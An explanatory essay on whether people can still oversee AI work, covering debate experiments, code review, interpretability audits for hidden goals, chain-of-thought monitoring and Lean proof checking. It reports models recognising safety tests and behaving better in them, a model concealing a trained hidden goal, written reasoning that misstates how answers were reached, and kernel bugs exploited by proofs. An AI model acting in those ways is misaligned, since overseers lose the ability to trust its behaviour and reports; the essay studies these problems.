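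Two other studies from 2024, both summarised in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), got different results on how much debate helps. Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when the judge could not see the story being debated, and helped less when the judge could. Their judges included people, who had no time limit. Kenton and colleagues used weak models to judge stronger ones in mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see the whole problem, and found smaller gains or none.

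Elasky and colleagues then studied when debate helps a judge who can see everything. One model proposed a solution to a programming contest problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model decided whether the solution was correct. In three of the five pairs of models they tested, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with hearing only from the proposer, on a scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Most of the gain came from judges rejecting wrong solutions that they would otherwise have accepted. The other two pairs showed no benefit.

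In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections instead of testing them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a company could check for both conditions, including with human judges, before relying on a critic.

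A judge who saw one solution and one critique, without the rebuttals, did about as well as a judge who saw the full exchange, with no measurable difference between them. If this were also true of people, they could judge the work with much less reading.

### Time, hidden text or the chance to ask questions?

| Study | Judges | Time allowed | Could the judge see the story or problem? | Effect of debate |
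|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | 194 people | 90 seconds | Yes | No clear gain |
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | 16 people | 5 minutes | Yes | No significant gain |
| Michael and colleagues | People, from a group of 19 | No fixed limit, but a penalty for each round | No | 10 points better than a single adviser |
| Arnesen and colleagues | A model | Not relevant | No | 4 points better after debate training |
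| Elasky and colleagues | Models | Not relevant | Yes | 7 to 16 points better in three pairs of five |

Differences in the time judges had are probably not the main reason the human studies disagree. A session in Michael and colleagues' experiment, where judges succeeded, was about 1,000 words, which takes around four minutes to read, while judges in the two-round experiment had five minutes for each judgement. However, Michael and colleagues' judges could stop and think for as long as they liked between rounds, and nobody recorded how much that helped.

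Hidden information fits the results better. If the judge can't see the story, every relevant quotation gives them new information, and an opponent has a reason to supply whatever the other side left out. Parrish and colleagues' judges already had the story and quotations for both sides, so the arguments could add little. Yet hidden information can't be the whole explanation, because three of Elasky and colleagues' pairs benefited even though the judge could see the entire problem. In those pairs, the critic could find a mistake that the judge couldn't.

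There is less evidence that interaction helps judges. Michael and colleagues let judges ask questions and Parrish and colleagues did not, but their experiments differed in too many other ways to isolate the effect of asking questions. In a preliminary test by Elasky and colleagues, letting a model judge ask questions made no significant difference, and they report that Khan and colleagues had found the same.

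The studies also compared debate with different baselines. Leaving out the cases in which judges abstained, judges in the two-round experiment were right 81 percent of the time without arguments and 78 percent with them. Michael and colleagues' judges were right 74 percent of the time with a single adviser and 84 percent with a debate. Debate therefore lowered accuracy by three percentage points in the first study and raised it by ten in the second. About half of that difference comes from the second study's lower baseline, since a single adviser who lies half the time is a poor source of help. Arnesen and colleagues found that most of debate's advantage over a single adviser disappeared when the judge heard from two advisers, one for each answer, who never replied to each other.

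Together, the experiments suggest that debate helps when a debater has something the judge lacks, such as the text or the skill to find an error, and the judge uses it. They are a poor guide to longer reviews, because no human judge in the timed experiments had more than ten minutes for a decision.

### Reviewing code at work

At work, reviewers mostly set their own time limits. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* drew on hour-long interviews with 17 developers in the summer of 2025. The developers skimmed and trusted the agent's plan and test results, but they also had ways of coping with code they did not understand. One usually trusted the model when it used an unfamiliar software library. Another had shipped a feature in Go, a language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit". A third gave the same task to two agents and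 was reassured when they agreed, which is reasonable only if the two agents tend to make different mistakes.

The developers varied in how closely they reviewed the agent's code. One read and approved every line that would join a larger system, because colleagues would later ask exactly how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Careful review took a lot of time, partly because asking the agent to fix one problem could change code elsewhere, and reviewers then had to check everything again. One developer spent "quite a bit of time" on a change as small as a font size, because they had not written the code and had to work out how it was organised.

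These interviews show how reviewers save time, but they contain no error rates. Twelve of the developers worked at the same company, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks, which are easier to review than the day-long jobs agents can now finish.

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) measured review on a much larger scale, using open-source AI projects from 224 organisations on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Programmers propose changes to a project by submitting a pull request, which others can review before accepting it. Bodkin and colleagues compared the first quarter of 2024, before AI agents were in common use, with the three quarters up to June 2026. Each of these quarters had between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted pull requests.

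Someone other than the author still formally reviewed about 80 percent of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, a share that had changed little. But for every thousand lines they reviewed, reviewers left 46 percent as many comments as in early 2024, and only 36 percent as many when the change showed signs of AI use.

Over the same period, the amount of code submitted by the typical regular contributor grew to 2.8 times its earlier level. If comments per line fell to 46 percent of their earlier level, each contributor's code received about 1.3 times as many comments as before (2.8 × 0.46). This estimate is rough because it combines a median with an average over all changes. Still, it suggests that reviewers were doing at least as much work as in 2024, spread over nearly three times as much code.

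A drop in comments does not prove that people understand less. A reviewer who reads a change closely and finds nothing wrong leaves no comment, and automatic tools may now catch some of the faults that people used to point out. The comparison between AI-assisted and other changes is also imprecise, because Bodkin and colleagues could detect AI use only when it left a trace. They found traces in 17 percent of changes and treat that share as a minimum.

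The decline was sharpest for 42 accounts that submit changes in bulk, apparently with automated tools. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 but less than 30 percent by 2026. Among projects that were active throughout, the 2026 share was around 40 percent.

Outsiders can't count review comments inside the leading AI companies, but Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75 percent of their new code. Anthropic also estimates that Claude "led" 26 percent of its research and development work in August 2026, meaning that Claude completed most of the task from a general request while a person supervised, corrected its course and approved the result. A person can do all of that without understanding how the result works. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".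 This is only one person's account, but he is one of the people an argument based on human review would have to rely on.

### Too hard and too much

Reviewers can fail because the work is too hard for them to understand or because there is too much of it to read. One could distinguish these causes by giving a reviewer a single piece of the work and a free week to check it. If she still can't say whether it is correct, the work is too hard for her; otherwise, she had too much to read.

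The outsiders who attempted GPQA mostly faced the first problem. With half an hour and access to the web, they did barely better than guessing, and there is little reason to think another half-hour would have helped much more. The QuALITY experiments reproduce the second problem on a small scale, since almost anyone can answer the questions after reading the story, but participants had only three minutes. The experiments in which debate helped human judges therefore show that it can spare people some reading, but they are weak evidence that it would help people judge work they could not follow even with plenty of time.

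Both problems look the same under the in-principle definition, which only requires that some number of hours would be enough. An outsider could learn to answer GPQA's physics questions by taking a physics degree, just as a reviewer could get through a year's worth of code in a year. But a company can finish reviewing a large amount of readable code by Friday if it divides the code among more reviewers, though they may miss some connections, while a physics degree can't be sped up by dividing it among several hundred people. Letting many outsiders vote doesn't help either, at least on GPQA Diamond, where most of the outsiders who tried each question got it wrong.

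Bodkin and colleagues expect the amount of AI work to overwhelm reviewers long before the work itself becomes too difficult for experts. Their figures on open-source projects and Leike's report that people can still read and understand what Anthropic's models produce are both consistent with this. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect both problems to grow, and write that supervision becomes harder as the gap in ability widens, "especially at machine scale and speed".

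Reviewers who stop reading code because there is too much of it may also become unable to follow it when they need to. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned a new programming library. Those who used AI were worse afterwards at understanding the library's concepts, reading code and debugging, and on average they saved no significant amount of time.

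When there is too much to review, a team has to choose between reviewing everything quickly and reviewing some of it carefully. Suppose a team has 200 hours a week for review and a careful review takes 30 minutes, so it can carefully review 400 changes a week. If AI agents start producing 1,200 changes a week, the team can spend ten minutes on each or keep reviewing 400 carefully. If a careful review catches 90 percent of serious faults and the team picks the 400 changes at random, it will catch about 30 percent of all serious faults. Quick reviews of all 1,200 changes are better if they catch more than that.

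Wen and colleagues gave students ten minutes to judge each program. The students rejected 70 percent of the faulty programs the model wrote before RLHF and 52 percent of those it wrote afterwards. These rates seem to favour quick reviews, though the programs were short answers to contest problems and the students knew that many would be wrong. A reviewer who has approved the last 50 changes without incident is likely to check the next one less carefully. The team could also improve on the second policy by choosing the riskiest changes to review, if it can recognise them without reading them.

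When reviewers have too much work, a manager can see unread changes pile up, unless reviewers approve changes they have only skimmed. It is harder to notice when the work is too difficult for them, because they can be confident and wrong. In Wen and colleagues' study, judges were more often completely confident in wrong answers about the stories after the model had been trained with RLHF. In Michael and colleagues' debates, judges who said they were at least 95 percent sure were right 88 percent of the time.

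## How long would it take a person to understand a neural network?

Reviewers who see only an AI system's output can miss a fault if the output looks right. Interpretability researchers look inside the system instead. A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds up the results and passes one number on. An engineer with a copy of the network can see all these numbers, but how long she would need to understand them depends on what she wants to know.

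### Working through a network by hand

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) calls a model *simulatable* if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation behind the prediction "in reasonable time". Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but thinks the ambiguity can span only several orders of magnitude because human cognition is so limited. For scale, an hour and a forty-year career are about five orders of magnitude apart.

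Large language models fail the test anywhere in that range. A model with 32 billion parameters does roughly 64 billion multiplications and additions to write each token (a word or piece of a word). At ten seconds per operation, a person would need 89,000 working years to work out one token by hand.

Lipton also distinguishes the size of a model from the work needed to make a single prediction. A decision tree is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions. A tree 20 questions deep can have a million end points, but a person answers only 20 questions to reach one. She can therefore check one decision in minutes without knowing what the rest of the tree would do.

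Matthew Barnett considered this definition incomplete. His example in *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* is Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses a move in a game by playing out many possible continuations. Nobody could do the whole search by hand in a reasonable time, but programmers know exactly how it works. Barnett suggested a different test, in which a person studies an algorithm for a few hours and then has to run it without notes, using a pen and blank paper. People could pass this test for tree search, however long it took to run, but would fail for a large neural network because they could not remember its weights.

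A reader objected that a person with enough time and paper can simulate any algorithm, since a person can simulate a Turing machine. Barnett agreed that this was true in principle and said that "practically simulatable" might be a better name for what he meant. A reader later pointed out that an algorithm may have a short description that nobody can find in the time available. The time it takes to understand a network therefore includes finding an explanation as well as reading it.

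One suggestion in that discussion was to measure both with *Kt complexity*, which adds the length of a program in bits to the logarithm of its running time. This gives running time far too little weight to serve as a human time budget. A running time of a trillion steps adds only 40 bits, the same as five letters of text, but a person taking ten seconds a step would need 1.4 million working years.

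Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, tested simulatability on 1,000 online participants and analysed the answers of the 930 who said they had fully tried and who passed a simple addition check. Each participant worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a yes or no) and a neural network. The networks were tiny, with at most five inputs and three neurons per hidden layer. Participants then predicted each model's output if one input changed slightly. A guess had a 50% chance of being right on each question.

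| Model | Worked out the answer correctly | Predicted the answer after a small change | Got both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

The more operations a model needed, the longer people took, and some spent over 30 minutes on a network. Only the decision trees showed a clear drop in accuracy as operations increased. The other models may have varied too little in size to show a trend. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with models that need more than about 100 operations. They had planned to include models with ten inputs but dropped them because participants in a pilot took so long.

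The result for small changes is more worrying than the slow arithmetic. Participants had just worked through the network's calculations and still had them on the screen, yet they did no better than guessing when asked what the network would do with a slightly different input. Like Beisbart's Susan, they had followed the steps without grasping how they were connected. Engineers would surely do better than online volunteers, but their networks would also be bigger.

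### Features, circuits and attribution graphs

To understand a language model, researchers look for a shorter description of its computation instead of working through it on paper, just as people do with any large program. In the approach Anthropic (2025) describes, researchers first identify *features*, the interpretable building blocks that a model uses in its computations, and then work out the *circuits* through which features interact to produce an output. One feature might represent Texas and another opposites. Many researchers had given up on reading individual neurons because a single neuron often seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

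An *attribution graph* is a map of the features behind one particular output. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe such a map as a directed graph, meaning points joined by arrows, that explains how the output and each of the features arose. Researchers make and read one roughly like this:

1. They train a second network to reproduce what the model's layers of neurons do, using features of which only a few are active at a time.
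2. They run a prompt through both networks and record which features are active. Whatever the second network fails to reproduce goes into the graph as an unexplained error.
3. For each pair of active features, they calculate how much the earlier one contributed to the later one, and draw an arrow of that strength.
4. They delete the weak arrows, which leaves paths from the words of the prompt to the output.
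5. A person looks at passages of text in which each remaining feature is active, gives the feature a name, groups similar features together and forms a hypothesis about what the paths do.
6. The person tests the hypothesis by suppressing or swapping features in the original model to see whether its output changes as predicted.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how Claude answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state where Dallas is located. The researchers found features for Dallas being in Texas, connected to others for the capital of Texas being Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses the intermediate step rather than a memorised answer.

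### Three hours for thirty words

According to Anthropic, it took "a few hours of human effort" to understand the circuits in such a graph, even for prompts of only tens of words. This is a rare published figure for how long it takes to understand part of a large network. It dates from March 2025, when researchers had less help from AI in writing explanations, and it applies to experts using tools their own team had built. The graphs captured only a fraction of the model's computation, and some of what they showed may have been an artefact of the method. The figure has no error rate, so we do not know how often a few hours of study led to the wrong explanation.

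Suppose a person needs three hours to understand how a model produced 30 words. The model's chain of reasoning on a hard problem might be 3,000 words long, which is 100 times as many. If the time needed grows in proportion to length, one person would need 300 hours, or more than seven weeks of full-time work, to understand how the model produced a single chain.

The actual time could be longer, because later passages depend on earlier ones. A hundred passages form 4,950 pairs, and spending three hours on each pair would take over seven working years. It could also be shorter, because the same features keep reappearing and the reader would have to work out what each one means only once. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

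A similar illustration shows how long it would take to go through a whole model. Suppose that researchers have broken a model down into 30 million features and that a person needs one minute to understand each. Understanding them all would take 500,000 hours, or 250 working years. A team of 250 could finish in a year, but by then the company would probably have replaced the model. No one person would know all 30 million features, and the team would still have to work out how they combine.

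### The ambitious and the pragmatic aim

Interpretability researchers disagree about whether to keep aiming for complete understanding. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists "ambitious" and "pragmatic" interpretability as separate orientations. Ambitious researchers want a complete account of a network's mechanisms, while pragmatic researchers judge their work by whether it helps with particular safety tasks.

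Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, had pursued the ambitious aim. In December 2025 the team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why it had changed course. Its members were disappointed with the field's progress, including their own. Second networks like those described above still left substantial errors, which showed no sign of disappearing. Networks also show *self-repair*, in which other parts compensate when researchers switch one off, so an important part can look unimportant. And models had begun to write long chains of reasoning and use tools, which added many more steps to explain.

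The team's main example of useful partial understanding is a safety test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to zero, but the model had become better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Without understanding most of the model, Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in its internal activity that corresponded to recognising a test. When they subtracted that direction, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8 percent of the time.

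Nanda's team allows that the ambitious aim of complete understanding might succeed "with time and investment", but objects to how long it could take. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and gives extra weight to the possibility that artificial general intelligence will arrive in two to five years. Wiblin's summary of a 2025 interview with Nanda gives a more modest target: detect 90 percent of the concepts a model is using 90 percent of the time, and fill the gaps with other methods.

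The protection that target would provide depends on which concepts the researchers miss. If they miss concepts at random, they overlook a given concept about 19 percent of the times the model uses it, and the chance of overlooking it ten times in a row is less than one in ten million. But if the concept is among the tenth that their tools cannot detect, they will miss it every time.

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the ambitious aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares studying a model's behaviour to debugging a program by having it print messages, each of which reveals only a little and may mislead. Understanding the mechanism is more like using a debugger, which can show a programmer several mistaken assumptions at once. He also expects future AI to look very different from current models, so a safety method that works for reasons nobody understands may stop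 working without warning.

In 2022, researchers explained how a small language model works out who receives something in sentences such as "John gave a drink to Mary". Their circuit had over two dozen components called attention heads, each with 64 channels, or at least about 1,500 channels in total. Gao and his colleagues later trained small models with most of the connections missing, and could explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao cites this as evidence of progress and estimates that a person could often fully understand such a circuit "with a day's work".

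However, a day's work covers one simple behaviour in a model built to be easy to understand. Gao says neurons chosen at random from these models are much less interpretable than the ones in the circuits his team isolated. He also says every existing method still scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding that researchers can devise. His next goal is an interpretable version of GPT-1, a model from 2018.

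One reader doubted that anyone could fully understand even a single answer. A person who only had to answer particular questions about the network, with plenty of time for each, would still have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that would make her answer wrong. To be certain, she would have to examine the whole network for every question. Another reader, who supported Gao, said that a "promising" approach should mean one that could lead somewhere with ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of AI labour. Ten years is at least twice the two to five years that worry Nanda's team most, so some of the disagreement is about how much time is left.

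Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in the same direction as Google DeepMind's. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to focus mainly on a long-term programme to understand neural networks fully. It now focuses more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because models have misbehaved in real systems and people need to know why.

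### Neurons with one main job

While both teams were lowering their aims, other researchers found that networks were easier to read than almost anyone had thought. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had been wrong to give up on neurons. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find the evidence that persuaded researchers to give up on them.

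His estimate comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and he counts each sign as a separate *pole*. Roughly 90 percent of the poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of a model's neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

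Cammarata attributes much of the earlier confusion to how a neuron's job spreads during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it had two unrelated jobs. He calls his essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

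Other studies support the general picture. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that circuits made of neurons can be as compact as circuits made of learned features, and that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether a model's verbs agree with their subjects. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of sampled cases.

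Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested whether short descriptions of neurons are accurate enough to make predictions. An AI judge given only a neuron's description could tell a passage that made the neuron fire from random text with 95 percent accuracy. In a stricter test, they switched a neuron off and replaced it with a simulation based on its description. The simulation repaired 73 percent of the damage that they thought a simulation could repair. The descriptions therefore contain useful information, but because the judge was an AI model, the tests didn't measure how quickly a person could use it.

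Some researchers are unconvinced. Nanda thinks Cammarata stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of a top model's inner workings, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

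Cammarata's 90 percent and Hilton's 0.01 percent could both be right, because they measure different things. Lipton had already distinguished between being able to work through a whole model and being able to explain each part intuitively, which he called *decomposability*. The new findings suggest that language models are much more decomposable than researchers believed. Hilton's figure measures how much of the whole model researchers can explain.

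### Do readable neurons make the whole network quicker to understand?

Readable neurons reduce the time needed to go through the parts. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers with 25,600 of these neurons in each, or about 1.6 million neurons and 3.3 million poles. At one minute a pole, a person could read descriptions of them all in about 27 working years. This is far less than the 250 years in the earlier illustration, though that was for a different model. Researchers also would not have to train a second network first. Cammarata's audit suggests that nobody can yet explain between 66,000 and 131,000 of these poles.

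But this only makes the network more like the ten-million-line program, in which every line was easy to read but the worst faults could still lie in how the parts interacted. The meaning of a part can also depend on the rest of the model. Lipton points out that a model of flu risk might give vaccination a positive or a negative weight depending on whether the model also includes old age. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that adds the name "John" both when a prompt is about the author of the fourth Gospel and when it is about John the Ripper, a tool for cracking passwords. An engineer who understands what this neuron does still has to look at other neurons to find out whether the model is dealing with scripture or password cracking.

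Each token also involves many neurons. When Tigges and colleagues kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons they compared in each layer, the model's error rose by 2.9 percent on the usual measure. In a model with 40 layers, this would leave 12,800 active neurons for every token, and reading about each for a minute would take 213 hours. Attribution graphs take a few hours to understand because researchers keep only the paths that matter most for one output.

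Larger models make this worse. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9 percent increase in error. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Even if each neuron stayed as readable as before, a person would have more of them to read for each token in a larger model.

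For a narrow question, though, readable neurons could save a lot of time. If about 100 neurons control whether verbs agree with their subjects, an engineer could read descriptions of them all in under two hours, once somebody had found the neurons. After Cammarata improved the architecture of an early image model, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, and he calls it the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands. But he had spent many months studying image and language models, and image models of that kind are far smaller than the language models companies now sell.

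### "No hidden goal anywhere"

Whether partial understanding is enough depends on the safety claim. It is usually easier to show that a model has a problem than that it does not, as with the program that might reveal its password. Examining a few features or neurons can be enough to show a problem, but ruling one out may require examining the whole network.

| Claim | What someone would need to understand |
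|---|---|
| This model has a hidden goal | The parts that pursue it |
| This model has no hidden goal anywhere | Every part, and how the parts combine on any input |
| The model recognised this test as a test | What was active during this test |
| The model never behaves differently in tests | What it does in every test and in ordinary use |
| Retraining left this dangerous knowledge in place | One place where the knowledge survives |
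| Retraining removed this dangerous knowledge | Everywhere the knowledge could be |

Researchers have had success with local claims. Anthropic trained a version of Claude to pursue the hidden goal of exploiting biases in the models that score its answers. The model tended not to reveal the goal when asked, but researchers found features related to it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used neurons to help an auditor find hidden behaviours in retrained models. They also found that most of the methods they tested for removing hazardous knowledge appeared only to hide it.

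An auditor who finds no hidden goal has much weaker evidence. Suppose a hidden goal in Qwen3-32B depends on 100 of the model's 3.3 million poles. An auditor who read 1,000 poles at random would have only a 3 percent chance of seeing any of those 100. For a 95 percent chance, she would have to read about 97,000. At a minute each, that would take around 1,600 hours, which many companies could afford to pay for.

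Recognising what she had found would be harder. One neuron might respond to signs that somebody is grading the model and another to praise, but a harmless model could have both. The goal would lie in how the model combines them, like the fault in the password example. An auditor who already suspects something can do better than reading neurons at random, for instance by comparing the model before and after retraining, but she is then searching for a particular kind of goal.

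Average scores don't help with rare behaviour either. The 2.9 percent increase in error is an average over a large amount of text. If a model behaves badly in one conversation in a million, researchers could omit all the responsible neurons from their explanation and the average would hardly change.

Some claims lie between these extremes. The claim "This model does not recognise any of our 500 tests as a test" has a fixed scope, so a team can estimate how long it would take to check. If each test takes three hours to analyse, the team needs 1,500 hours. The conclusion would cover only those tests and only what the team's tools can detect. That is much weaker than "no hidden goal anywhere", but it could be enough to decide whether to trust the test results. Some researchers hope to get stronger guarantees by turning explanations of circuits into proofs about a model's behaviour.

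### Reading what the model writes

A much faster way to learn about a model's reasoning is to read the chain of thought that many models write before they answer. At 250 words a minute, a person can read 3,000 words in 12 minutes, compared with the 300 hours in the illustration above.

But the written reasoning may not be how the model reached its answer. Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one that estimates the total and one that works out the last digit. When asked how it did the sum, Claude describes carrying the one, the method taught in school. When researchers gave Claude a hard problem and a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint and wrote steps that led there. Someone reading these steps would understand each one but be mistaken about where the answer came from.

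The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and cites this improvement as one reason monitoring a model's internal activity has become more urgent. The Institute warns that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

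## What must people still understand once a machine has checked the proof?

A mathematical proof can cover every input a system will receive, including those nobody tested, and a computer can check the proof without anyone examining the system's reasoning or neurons. People still have to understand the statement being proved and decide whether it is the one they need, which can take a little work or a great deal.

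### How a small program checks a long proof

In Lean, each statement is a *type*, roughly a kind of object, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. A proof that A implies B is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. For example, a function might turn a proof that n is even into a proof that n² is even. Given a proof that 6 is even, it produces a proof that 36 is even. Given a proof that 7 is odd, Lean rejects the step because that proof has the wrong type.

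Lean's *kernel* makes these comparisons. It applies the same fixed list of rules to every proof, whoever wrote it. A correct kernel will reject a faulty proof even if the rest of Lean, and any AI system that writes proofs in it, are full of mistakes. The idea is about fifty years old. Paulson (2026) describes in *Why is it all in the kernel?* how the computer scientist Robin Milner designed a programming language to seal off the part of a proof assistant that can create theorems.

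People who rely on Lean therefore need to trust one fairly short program, which experts can study once instead of studying every proof. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), reports that one new kernel checks the whole of Mathlib, about 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds. A person reading at ten seconds a line would need three and a half working years to get through it.

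Kernels can have bugs, however. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about a simple rule for generating numbers. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that Lean's kernel failed to check one part of certain nested definitions, and the proof exploited the gap. The proof also got past nanoda, a separately written checker, because Kumar's copy was a week out of date and had an unrelated bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving a report.

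This made Paulson doubt the value of second checkers, since he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Several such cases emerged a few days later, when Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel. According to de Moura, nanoda caught all the mistakes the system found. Lean now comes with four extra kernels. Claude wrote one of them and proved, under close human supervision, that it is consistent, meaning it cannot accept a proof of a falsehood. That proof assumes that the underlying set theory is consistent, and a compiler bug could still cause errors.

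People also depend on the software that displays the result. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, Ilunga (2026) describes a bug in how Lean cuts up strings, outside the kernel, that put the blue ticks of a checked proof next to a nonsensical one. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit Lean's remaining flaws to prove something false. He also notes that, by 20 November, nobody had needed to retract any AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had failed.

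### A correct proof that no account is overdrawn

The larger danger is a correct proof of the wrong statement. Suppose a bank wants software that never lets customers withdraw more than they have. An engineer writes the requirement in Lean as "for every balance b and withdrawal w, b − w is at least zero", and Lean accepts a one-line proof:

`theorem never_overdrawn (b w : ℕ) : b - w ≥ 0 := Nat.zero_le _`

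The symbol ℕ stands for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. None is negative, so when Lean subtracts them, it stops at zero, and 50 − 80 = 0. The theorem is true for every b and w, but it isn't about the bank's software, which might still pay out £80 from an account holding £50.

The engineer should have proved that the program approves a withdrawal only if w ≤ b. Even that proof would depend on a model of how the bank works. If the model assumes that withdrawals happen one at a time, it leaves out the case where a customer with £50 takes £40 from each of two machines because both read the balance before either updated it. And if the bank wanted customers never to owe it money, checking withdrawals would not be enough, because a £5 monthly fee can overdraw an account holding £2.

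A machine can check the proof, but people still have to check the formal statement, the model it assumes, and whether the statement expresses what they wanted. Any one of these can be wrong even when the other two are right.

Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, set the same trap deliberately. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. He replaced the requirement that the two primes add up to the target with the requirement that their sum minus the target equals zero, using a subtraction that stops at zero. The primes 3 and 3 then qualify for a target of 20, because 6 − 20 counts as 0. All six kernel checks accepted the proof. He tried the same pair on 999,998 even targets, and 3 + 3 equalled only one of them, 6.

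People usually notice when a statement is too strong, because they can't prove it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero. This version is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so a working kernel will reject any attempted proof. By contrast, a statement that is too weak, like the bank's, is easier to prove.

Reading the statement can also take a long time. The classification of finite simple groups is a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. An AI company, Axiom, has proved it in Lean, and according to Xena the statement relies on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions in an AI-written library. At ten seconds a line, reading them would take under 16 hours, but comparing each definition with the mathematical literature would take much longer. Xena reports meeting no one who claimed to have carefully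 checked the most intricate definitions, and calls the existence of a proof by far the best evidence that they are right. A proof is good evidence when a wrong definition would make the theorem false, but it is no help in a case like the bank's, where the mistake made the theorem trivially true.

Sometimes the formal statement is missing. OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of their theorems came with Lean code. Xena found that in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed so.

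A written explanation can also differ from the proof the machine checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave ChatGPT a mistaken argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The argument factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 when x = 0. ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid Lean proof. Anyone told that Lean had verified the original argument would have believed a false reason for a true theorem. Bastounis and colleagues also found that OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, states stronger intermediate results than its Lean code proves. They conclude that the Lean proof cannot show the paper is right, without claiming that the paper is wrong.

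### Proofs that nobody can survey

Philosophers have argued about unread proofs since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ (the four-colour theorem). They reduced the problem to more than 1,800 arrangements of regions and used over 1,000 hours of computer time to check them all.

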